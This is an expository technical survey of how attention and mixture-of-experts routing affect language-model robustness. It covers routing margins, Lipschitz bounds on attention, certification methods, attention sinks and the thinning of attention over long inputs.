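# How attention and mixture-of-experts routing affect the robustness of language models

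## Attention, expert routing and what counts as robustness

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token separately. A dense model uses the same feed-forward parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small network called the router selects a few of them for each token.

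Robustness is, loosely, a model's ability to keep giving good answers when its input changes in ways that should not matter or no longer resembles the training data. It is hard to tell whether attention and expert routing help or hurt robustness, because researchers rarely compare two architectures while holding everything else fixed. Released models usually differ in training data, size, length of training and safety tuning as well as in architecture, and any of these could explain a gap in robustness.

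Theoretical arguments don't settle whether MoE routing helps or hurts robustness either. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) gives an argument for each side. An MoE model has more parameters than a dense model that uses the same amount of compute, and larger networks tend to withstand adversarial inputs better. But a router can send two nearly identical inputs to different experts, and if those experts compute different things, the output changes abruptly.

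### One token through a layer

Take the sentence "The bank raised its rate" and follow the last token, "rate". The model represents it as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices and gets a query, a key and a value. Every earlier token has its own key and value. The head takes the dot product of the query of "rate" with each key, which gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

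$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $i$ is the current token, $j$ and $m$ run over the tokens up to it, and $d$ is the dimension of a query. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ stops the scores from growing with $d$. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score from 2 to 4 increases its weight to 0.94. The exponential makes attention selective, but a moderate change in a score can therefore redistribute most of the weight. No weight reaches zero, and the weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head.

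A layer runs many heads in parallel, combines their outputs using another matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. The vector for "rate" now contains some information about "bank", and it enters the feed-forward step.

In an MoE model that step begins with the router. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the form that most open models share:

$$s=W_rx+b_r,\qquad S=\mathrm{TopK}(s,k),\qquad g_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j\in S}\exp(s_j)},\qquad y=\sum_{i\in S}g_i\,E_i(x)$$

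The router multiplies the token's vector $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ and adds a constant vector $b_r$ to produce one score per expert. Top-k routing runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores. This set, $S$, is the token's route at that layer. A softmax over the scores of the experts in $S$ gives the weights $g_i$, and the layer's output $y$ is the weighted sum of the outputs of these experts $E_i$.

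Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and −1.0, and $k$ is 2. The first two experts run, with weights 0.62 and 0.38. The routing margin, which is the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one, is only 0.1. If a tiny change in $x$ lifts the third score just past the second, the third expert's weight jumps from zero to about 0.38 and the second expert's drops to zero. Attention weights also change quickly, but always continuously.

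Some designs apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing experts. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) describes a router that applies a linear projection, then softmax, then top-k. This order selects the same experts as applying softmax after the selection, because softmax preserves the ranking, but it gives them different weights. In the example, the weights would be 0.45 and 0.28, and a rise in the score of an unselected expert would lower both.

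### Published configurations

Researchers in this area often study Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to its developer, Qwen, the model has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, of which 8 process each token. This allows about 1.4 trillion combinations of experts at a single layer. Its attention has 32 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so eight query heads share each set. The table compares it with the three other models that Yoon and colleagues examined.

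| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 48 | 128 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21B | 3.6B | 24 | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16B | 2.4B | 27 | 64 | 6, plus 2 that always run |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7B | 1.3B | 16 | 64 | 8 |

A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for one token. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about 6% of its experts but about 11% of its parameters, because attention and the other shared parts process every token.

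MoE is now the normal design for large open-weight models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a curated catalogue that counts some models derived from others, had 93 entries dated 2026 by late November. Of these, 71 have MoE layers, and the largest dense model has 33 billion parameters. Li and Wicker report that, when they wrote, every open model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard was an MoE. The sparsest designs use a much smaller share of their experts per token than Qwen3 does. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters and routes each token to 16 of 896 experts.

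### Keeping the experts in use

Without some correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then get too little training signal to improve. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained a small MoE with top-1 routing and no correction. Within 100 training steps, most of its layers were sending nearly every token to a single expert.

The older remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, wrote it as

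$$\alpha N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_iP_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength (they used 0.01). With 128 experts, $N\sum f_iP_i$ equals 1 when the tokens spread evenly and 128 when one expert takes everything with certainty. Since $f_i$ counts hard choices, it has no gradient. Training acts through $P_i$, and pushes hardest against the experts that are already busiest.

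Fedus and colleagues also capped the number of tokens an expert could process from one batch. Tokens over the cap, typically under 1% of all tokens, skipped the experts and went on to the next layer unchanged, so how a token was processed could depend on the other tokens in its batch. Some later models have no such cap.

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that a strong penalty for uneven use of experts can conflict with specialization and hurt the main task. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) describes how current models loosen this pressure in different ways. Early systems computed the loss over a small group of tokens, often all from one domain, so even the tokens in a page of program code had to be spread over all the experts. Qwen3 computes it over the whole training batch, so some experts can process mostly code as long as others process mostly something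 else. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a bias to each expert's score before the top-k choice. Training lowers the bias for overloaded experts and raises it for idle ones. In the variant in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the bias affects only which experts run. The model computes their weights by applying a sigmoid to each unbiased score separately. The routing margin in such a model has to include the bias, because the biased scores determine which experts are chosen.

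None of these methods checks whether a particular token went to a suitable expert. Yoon and colleagues work out why the main training objective doesn't either. If $C$ is the prediction loss on a token, its gradient with respect to the score of a chosen expert $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j}=g_j\,\nabla_yC\cdot\bigl(E_j(x)-y\bigr)$$

and for an expert outside the route it is zero. Training can adjust the weights inside the route it ran, but it gets no direct signal about how the same token would have fared with the next expert in line. Load balancing helps a little, by making neglected experts run more often. Still, nothing in the standard recipe requires neighbouring experts to agree on tokens near the boundary between them, and that agreement decides how much a small margin matters.

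### Four meanings of robustness

Papers on this subject use the one word for several properties. The narrowest is stability under small numerical changes to inputs or activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. Formally, one asks how large the loss can get over all changes $z$ up to a given size:

$$\max_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\bigl(f(x+z),y\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the correct answer, $\ell$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the size limit. For example, a researcher might shift every number in the vectors for "The film was dull" by at most 0.01 and check whether a classifier still labels the review negative. Finding the worst possible $z$ is computationally hard for a neural network, so researchers follow gradients to find a bad one. A model that withstands a weak search may fail under a better one. This threat is realistic for images, because an attacker can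 alter pixel values slightly, but nobody can type a slightly shifted word vector. In language models, small numerical changes come from low-precision arithmetic or from researchers who inject noise.

The usual summary of this kind of stability is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The function $f(x)=3x$ has $L=3$: move the input by 0.1 and the output moves by 0.3. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$, $L$ is the length of the weight vector $w$. A small constant gives a guarantee. If the gap between a classifier's top two scores is 1, and that gap has a Lipschitz constant of 5, no change smaller than 0.2 can flip the answer. A large constant proves much less, since it describes the worst pair of inputs anywhere and typical inputs may behave far better. A top-k MoE layer generally has no finite constant at all.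 Two inputs on either side of a routing boundary can be as close together as one likes while their outputs stay a fixed distance apart.

Changes to text are a separate category, which includes typos, paraphrases, and strings that an attacker has searched for to make the model fail. If a customer writes "I want to cancle my order", the support model should still cancel it. A typo that looks minor to a reader may change the model's input a lot, because the tokenizer can split the misspelled word into other tokens with quite different vectors.

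Under distribution shift, the inputs differ from the training data even though nobody has tampered with them. For example, a hospital might use a model trained to sort complaints from bank customers on complaints from patients. Each message is ordinary, but the vocabulary, length and mix of topics have all changed.

The last kind of robustness is resistance to shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but aren't what the task is about. Suppose a model must say whether two sentences contradict each other, and most of the contradictory pairs in its training data contain the word "not". The model can score well by looking for "not", but it will then call "The dog is asleep" and "The dog is not awake" a contradiction.

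Success on one of these does not imply success on the others, so extending a result from one to another requires a separate argument or experiment. The model that looks for "not" may be very stable under numerical noise, since noise of that size leaves the word recognizable, and it may cope with typos everywhere else in the sentence. A numerical guarantee with radius 0.01 does not cover typos whose tokens lie further away than that, or a hospital's complaints, which lie outside any such radius. A model can also be too stable. A function that always returns the same answer has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but a useful model has to change its answer when someone inserts "not" into a sentence.

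### Two ways to match an MoE with a dense model

A comparison of dense and MoE models also needs a rule for what counts as the same size. If the models have equal active parameters, they use about the same computation per token, but the MoE stores more parameters in total, often several times more. If the MoE is more robust, the reason may be this extra capacity rather than the routing. If the models instead have equal total parameters, the dense model uses all of them on every token while the MoE uses only a fraction, so any robustness advantage for the dense model may come only from the extra computation.

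Wael ran both comparisons with the same data and training recipe, on models small enough for one consumer graphics card. The scores measure ordinary language modelling, and a lower loss is better.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, equal active | 14.89M | 14.89M | 1.655 |
| MoE, 2 of 4 experts | 21.06M | 14.77M | 1.579 |
| Dense, equal total | 21.06M | 21.06M | 1.561 |

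The MoE narrowly loses when the totals are equal and wins under the other rule, and the order was the same in all three repetitions. The dense model's lead under equal totals can be much wider when the experts are very sparse. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the dense model with the same total won clearly, using about 93 times as much active computation.

Matching parameter counts doesn't keep the rest of the network the same, either. To match them, Wael had to change the models' width and, with it, the number of query heads, to 10 in the smaller dense model, 4 in the MoE model and 6 in the larger dense model. This is harmless in a study of loss, but in a study of robustness it means that attention and expert routing change together. Released models have the same problem. The nearest dense relatives of Qwen3-30B-A3B are Qwen3-4B, which is close in active parameters, and Qwen3-32B,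 which is close in total parameters. By Qwen's figures, they have 36 and 64 layers, compared with 48 in the MoE model, and both have twice as many key-value heads.

Differences in training data also complicate comparisons between MoE and dense models. In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) compared the two with the same total parameters and training compute. Since an MoE uses less compute per token, it can train on more tokens within the same budget. Their 2-billion-parameter MoE models beat the dense one only when between about 15% and 48% of the parameters were active, and the best of them, at 20%, was trained on 4.6 times as much text. Repeating a smaller dataset preserved most of the advantage, but *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that MoE models overfit more than dense ones to repeated data. The amount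 of data can even reverse the ranking. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion.

The fair rule depends on the question. Someone with a fixed computing budget per token should match active parameters, while someone limited by memory should match total parameters. To find out whether routing itself changes robustness, one would want to compare the MoE with dense models on either side of it in size, as in Wael's design, and to measure the accuracy of all three on unaltered inputs. Both accuracies matter because a model that falls from 90% to 60% under attack loses more than one that falls from 80% to 58%, but is still more accurate.

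## How much a small input change can move the output of attention

Attention has no routing boundary, so its output never jumps, but it can still change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be any size.

Their proof looks at how a token's output responds to a change in that token's own vector. Suppose each token is a single number $x_j$, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $c\,x_ix_j$, and the value of each token is the number itself. The slope is then

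$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i}=a_{ii}+c\,a_{ii}\,x_i(x_i-o_i)+c\,\mathrm{Var}_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}x_j^2-\Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}x_j\Bigr)^2$$

where $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights and $o_i$ is the output, as before. The last term contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights. It appears because a nudge to $x_i$ changes each score in proportion to $x_j$. Weight therefore moves from tokens at one end of the range to tokens at the other, and the average moves further when the two ends are far apart. If $x_i=0$, all the scores are zero, the weights are equal and the middle term vanishes. The slope is then $1/n$ plus $c$ times the ordinary variance of the $n$ tokens, and nothing limits that variance.

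Take three tokens, 0, $M$ and $-M$, with all weight matrices equal to 1 and no scaling. The first token gives each token a weight of 1/3, so its output is 0. The variance is $2M^2/3$ and the slope is $2M^2/3+1/3$, which is 1 when $M=1$ and 67 when $M=10$. In the second case, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output to 0.67. (In a language model, where a token only sees earlier ones, the same calculation applies if the 0 comes last.)

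However, the output changes steeply only over a short range. Moving the token to 0.1 gives an output of 5.8, and moving it to 0.5 gives 9.9. The output is a weighted average, so it can't exceed 10 while the first token stays below 10. There is no limit to how suddenly attention can switch between tokens, but the spread of the values limits how far the output moves.

The unbounded slope comes from the multiplications before and after softmax. The size of the other tokens magnifies a small input change once when the query is multiplied by the keys, and again when the attention weights are multiplied by the values, so the slope grows with $M^2$. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) shows that softmax on its own has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, and measured ratios of output change to input change just under that on attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3.

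### Inputs of limited size

In a real transformer, a normalisation layer limits the size of the vectors that enter attention. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, divides by the root mean square and applies a learned scale. As Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, every token that reaches attention then lies within a radius $R$ that depends only on the model's learned parameters. The slope of attention is therefore bounded, although Kim and colleagues warn that a finite bound can still be too large to be useful.

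Normalisation can also amplify small input changes. RMSNorm with a scale of 1 turns the vector (0.01, 0) into (1.41, 0) and the vector (0, 0.01) into (0, 1.41), so two inputs 0.014 apart end up 2 apart. LayerNorm behaves the same way when a vector's entries are nearly equal, because its slope contains a factor of one over their standard deviation (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which keeps this slope finite.

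For causal attention, the kind in language models, Castin and colleagues prove that a single head satisfies

$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\bigl(\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n\bigr)^{1/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the value matrix, and $A$ combines the query and key matrices with the scaling. The norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the square root of the number of tokens. If both norms and $R$ are 1, it is about 25 for 100 tokens and 49 for 400.

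The square root comes from measuring the change in all $n$ outputs together. If 100 positions all copy one token, shifting that token by 0.1 shifts each of the 100 outputs by 0.1, and their combined change is $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1$, even though no single output moves further than the token did. Castin and colleagues show that, for attention without the causal mask, some inputs reach a slope of at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$, so a worst-case bound can't grow more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Their proof holds only when $n$ is below a certain limit, but that limit is extremely high for the values they measured in GPT-2 and in BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder.

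Earlier bounds were much looser. The one in Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, a study of image transformers, is

$$L\le n(n+1)\,(\|X\|_F+\delta)^2\,\|W_V\|\,\bigl(\|W_Q\|\|W_K\|+1\bigr)$$

for changes of size up to $\delta$ around an input $X$, where $\|X\|_F$ is the length of all its token vectors strung together. Consider 100 one-dimensional tokens of size 1, with all weights equal to 1 and a tiny $\delta$. This formula gives about 2 million. The version of Castin and colleagues' bound for unmasked attention gives 39, and holds for every input of that size.

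A third bound depends on how the attention weights are distributed. Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include a factor for how strongly softmax responds at the current weights. This factor is 0 when one token has all the weight and $1/n$ when $n$ tokens share it evenly. The factor reaches its maximum of 1/2, and the head is most sensitive, when two tokens split the weight equally. Yudin and colleagues found their bound tighter than earlier ones on several image models and built a training penalty from it.

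On ordinary text, the slope usually grows more slowly with the number of tokens $n$ than it does in the worst case. Castin and colleagues took extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news dataset, and computed the slope of individual attention layers at each extract. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. At that rate, quadrupling the length multiplies the slope by about 1.4, compared with 2 in the worst case. They also constructed inputs on which the slope grew as $\sqrt n$. For BERT, the vectors in these inputs were about the same size as those from real text, but they were fed straight into an attention layer, and there may be no sentence that produces them.

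The trained GPT-2 was an exception, with a slope that sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer extracts had larger vectors after LayerNorm. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the slope can grow quickly and still stay below the upper bound. But the trained GPT-2 is the model in the experiment most like a current language model, and 100 tokens is a very short text today. The $n^{1/4}$ rate is therefore a weak basis for predictions about current models.

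### Changing the scores or the weights

Kim and colleagues proposed to remove the problem at its source by scoring tokens according to distance. In their L2 attention, the score between two tokens is

$$-\frac{\|Wx_i-Wx_j\|^2}{\sqrt d}$$

with the same matrix $W$ producing queries and keys. The sharing is necessary, because with two separate matrices the constant can again be infinite. The design also multiplies each head's output by one more matrix built from $W$. In the three-token example, the slope is now 1.4 at $M=1$ and 1.0 at $M=10$. A distant token would still move the average a lot if it had any weight, but its weight shrinks like $e^{-M^2}$, much faster than $M^2$ grows. The resulting bound does not depend on the size of the input. It still grows with length, as $\sqrt n\log n$ in ordinary Euclidean distance.

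To see how much this worsens predictions, Kim and colleagues trained small models to predict text one character at a time on Penn Treebank, a standard corpus. They also tried dividing L2 attention by its bound, which keeps the constant at or below 1. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) of models trained at a fixed learning rate.

| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention | L2 attention divided by its bound |
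|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 4 | 1.032 | 1.040 | 1.135 |
| 8 | 1.017 | 1.024 | 1.079 |
| Best depth | 1.017 (8 layers) | 1.008 (12 layers) | 1.029 (16 layers) |

With few layers, the constraint worsens prediction, but adding layers recovers most or all of the lost quality. Adding layers beyond 10 was not an option for dot-product attention in these experiments, because the deeper models failed to train at a fixed learning rate. Kim and colleagues measured prediction quality and training stability but did not attack the models.

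Hu and colleagues did, on images, while testing a gentler remedy. They left dot-product attention as it was and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum\bigl[\sigma_{\max}^2(W_Q)+\sigma_{\max}^2(W_K)+\sigma_{\max}^2(W_V)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all heads and layers, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Smaller singular values lower the bound on the slope, but the penalty does not guarantee a particular value. LipsFormer, an earlier design, replaces several parts of the transformer, including attention and normalisation, with smoother versions. The next table shows the models' accuracies, in percent, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

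| Attention | Clean, normal training | Attacked, normal training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 79.1 | 10.8 | 60.8 | 32.6 |
| L2 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 51.2 | 27.0 |
| LipsFormer | 65.8 | 3.8 | 45.0 | 21.1 |
| Dot-product with penalty | 80.0 | 11.6 | 62.3 | 32.8 |

The two designs with stronger theoretical guarantees did worse than ordinary attention, both on clean images and under attack. The comparison may be unfair to them because the models started from pretrained weights, and weights learned with dot-product attention would suit the other designs poorly. Even so, a better bound on the attention layer didn't make the model more robust.

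The penalty did not lower accuracy on ImageNet, but it gained little there, and its larger gains elsewhere were measured against a weak attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it raised the accuracy of a normally trained model from 31.9% to 52.9% against an attack that takes two gradient steps. Against AutoAttack, a much stronger suite of attacks, it raised accuracy only from 9.1% to 10.4%. On the related CIFAR-100, with adversarial training, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 61.2% to 54.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.1% to 22.8%. Normal training took about 1.5 times as long with the penalty, compared with 2.5 times for L2 attention.

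### From vectors to words

Text, unlike an image, changes in whole tokens, and each replacement moves a vector by a definite distance, often a large one. The slope at the original token may therefore be almost useless for predicting the effect, and a model that barely responds to tiny changes can still reverse its output when one token is replaced. In the example with $M=10$, the slope at 0 is 67, but replacing the 0 with a 1 moves the output by only 10. The slope at 1 is 0.01, but replacing the 1 with a −1 moves the output from 10 to −10.

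A guarantee for text must therefore cover the whole distance between the vectors for the original word and its replacement. The guaranteed radius is again the margin, the gap between the top two scores, divided by the Lipschitz constant of that gap. Luo and colleagues show that this constant is at most $\sqrt2$ times the constant of the whole classifier. With a margin of 1 and a classifier constant of 10, this bound gives a radius of about 0.07. If the vectors for "good" and "great" are 1 apart, the guarantee doesn't cover swapping the two words.

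Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because they change the number of tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between inputs of different lengths. One solution is to count edits. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method that trains a classifier whose margin changes by at most 1 for each character inserted, deleted or replaced. If the margin is 2.5, no two edits can change the answer. LipsLev works for convolutional text classifiers, which have no attention.

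### What certification achieves for transformers

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ways of certifying a network, which means proving that no input change below a given size can alter its answer. Formal verification treats the network as a system of constraints and searches for a counterexample. Exact verification is NP-complete even for simple feed-forward networks, so it is impractical at the size of a language model. Randomised smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any model, but it is slow and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant can be certified from a single run. Under all three methods, an answer can be certified as stable even if it is confidently wrong.

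Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) applied the last approach to language models in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They modified attention, removed the normalisation layers and capped the singular values of the weight matrices throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted the next token of web text correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. They matched the baseline only by letting the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which leaves a certified radius of practically zero.

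Such a number mostly reflects how the bound is calculated. It combines the worst cases of successive layers, largely by multiplication, and a factor of 2 at each of 100 steps already gives $10^{30}$. No real input is likely to trigger every worst case at once. In the model with the bound of $10^{264}$, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The constrained model may well be the more stable of the two, but the certificate can't show it. Tighter bounds on attention alone would not fix this, because the looseness builds up across the whole network. (In an MoE model, the jumps between experts would also have to be dealt with.)

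Other researchers certify against a narrower threat, the replacement of words by others such as synonyms. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how much a substitution can change the output and trains the model to keep that limit low. It describes an earlier approach as effective only up to two replaced words. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound how quickly the slope itself can change. The effect of a substitution then has a linear part and a quadratic part, as in

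$$|\Delta f|\le s\,r+\tfrac12 h\,r^2$$

in one dimension, where $s$ is the slope at the original word, $h$ the largest curvature and $r$ the distance to the new word. With $s=0.5$, $h=2$ and $r=0.3$, the output can change by at most 0.24. This fits text better than a slope alone, since it covers the whole step from one word to the other. Bouri and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 23.4% higher than with earlier methods, with competitive accuracy on unaltered text.

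Smoothing is the more practical choice for large language models because it needs no access to their internals. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, on film reviews, news articles and school mathematics problems. It creates 1,000 versions of each input by substituting words, and certifies how many substitutions can be made without changing the answer. With 2,000 examples from each dataset, that makes 2 million altered texts per dataset. The guarantee covers only substitutions, not attacks that add a sentence. Because the method treats the model as a black box, it could certify a dense model or an MoE in the same way, but it cannot show whether attention is what makes an answer fragile.

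## How a few tokens can capture attention

The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a head reads ten tokens with equal scores, which gives each a weight of 0.10. If the score of one irrelevant token rises by 3, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+9}\approx0.69$$

Each of the other nine drops to 0.034, although nothing about them has changed. The head's output now consists mostly of the irrelevant token's value.

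A relevant token with a large lead is harder to displace. If its score is 5 above those of nine others, it has 94% of the weight, and it still has 84% after one of the others rises by 3. Heads that spread their weight widely are therefore easier to capture than heads that have settled on one token. (A head that has learned to read a shortcut word may settle firmly on the wrong one.)

### Attention sinks

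In most large language models, one token, often the first, draws a great deal of attention on almost every input, regardless of its meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink. Many models put a special start marker first. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the attention heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. These made up 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

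The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head whose query matches no token must still put that weight somewhere. Early tokens are a convenient place because every later token can attend to them. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this account to Xiao and colleagues, who named the phenomenon in 2023. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token is special because it can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes other tokens into it and its representation stays the same whatever follows.

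Attending to a sink can effectively switch an attention head off. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Google's Gemma 7B that reacts when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The marker has the shortest value vector, so attending to it adds very little to the current token's vector.

A review in *BOS Summary* (2026) lists further explanations for sinks. Some researchers trace them to extremely large activations in a few dimensions, which explains how sinks form more than why models need them. Others argue that sinks hold global information that shapes the output. In a causal language model, a fixed start marker can't hold information about the particular input because it can't attend to later tokens. This explanation therefore better fits sinks elsewhere, such as those on image patches.

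Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks make a model more robust. Each attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, so a change to one token spreads to others over successive layers. Weight on a sink slows this mixing. If the ten-token example also had a sink holding 80% of the weight, each of the ten tokens would have a weight of 0.02. Raising the irrelevant token's score by 3 would then increase its weight to 0.29 instead of 0.69. The token would still have 20 times the weight of any other ordinary token, but it would move the output less.

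They support this theoretically with a bound on how strongly one token can affect another after many layers. The bound adds up the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens. But it treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out the shifts in weight that can make attention's slope very large, as the previous section showed.

They also tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing a single word, for example from "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's internal representations when they removed the start marker. This supports their argument, but they measured representations, not answers, and an input without the start marker is unfamiliar to Gemma.

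Removing a sink can severely damage a model, depending on how it was trained. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters with and without a start marker. In the table, a head has a sink if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention.

| Start marker in training | Input when tested | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
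| Always first | Marker, then text | 91% | 2.69 |
| Always first | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 15 tokens, and a loss of 7.56 to choosing among about 1,900. The model trained without a marker did well because it used whatever token came first as its sink. Another model was trained with a marker at the start of each document, but not always at the start of its input. Without the marker, half of its heads still had a sink, and its loss barely changed. The damage therefore came when the sink disappeared, but the model that lost its sink had also never been trained on an input without a marker.

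The heads that mostly attend to a sink may matter less than the sink itself. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that many of these heads are redundant, even in models that break down without the start marker. Diffusion language models, which revise a whole passage over several steps, barely need sinks. *Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that masking their main sinks causes only minor losses.

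### Thinning over long inputs

Attention can also fail in the opposite way, when a head spreads its weight so thinly that no token has much influence. Suppose all of a head's scores lie within a range of width $\delta$. One token gets the most weight when it has the highest possible score and the other $n-1$ tokens have the lowest, so

$$a_{\max}\le\frac{e^\delta}{e^\delta+n-1}$$

With $\delta=5$, the limit is 0.94 for ten tokens, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.0015 for 100,000.

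Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that such a range exists for any trained transformer with a finite vocabulary and softmax attention over its whole input. As the number of tokens $n$ grows, every attention weight must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$. A token could keep its weight from shrinking only if its lead over the others grew like $\ln n$, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also shows. To hold half the weight against competitors with equal scores, a token needs a lead of 6.9 among 1,000 tokens and 13.8 among a million.

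How soon thinning matters depends on the spread of a head's scores. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Gemma 2B and found an average spread of 5.7 across its heads. A head with that spread can put at most about 7% of its weight on one token out of 4,000. The largest spread was 14.8, which would let a head put up to 72% on one token out of a million. Thinning can therefore affect typical heads at ordinary lengths while having almost no effect on the sharpest ones.

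The same researchers trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, its attention focused sharply on the right item. As they kept doubling the number of items, its attention weights became more even.

Spreading attention thinly across many tokens doesn't always harm a layer's output. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that the value matrix can remove the contribution of irrelevant tokens. If the relevant token has a weight of 0.07 and the others add nothing, the output vector still points in the right direction, and a later normalisation layer can restore its length. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model will give wrong answers on long inputs.

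### Position, distraction and length

Models often find a fact most easily when it is near the start or end of a long input. In 2023, Liu and colleagues called the weaker performance on facts in between "lost in the middle." *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models usually do best when the fact is near the end, but also reports a case where the start was better.

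Training can almost remove the effect of position. *LongCrafter* (2026) tested models with the relevant document at different positions among 20. As the document moved later, accuracy fell to about 71% for a Llama 3.1 8B trained on one earlier dataset and to 40% for a Qwen2.5 7B trained on another. Versions trained on LongCrafter's own data were nearly perfect at every position and gave the evidence more attention. Softmax therefore doesn't make this weakness unavoidable, at least at this length.

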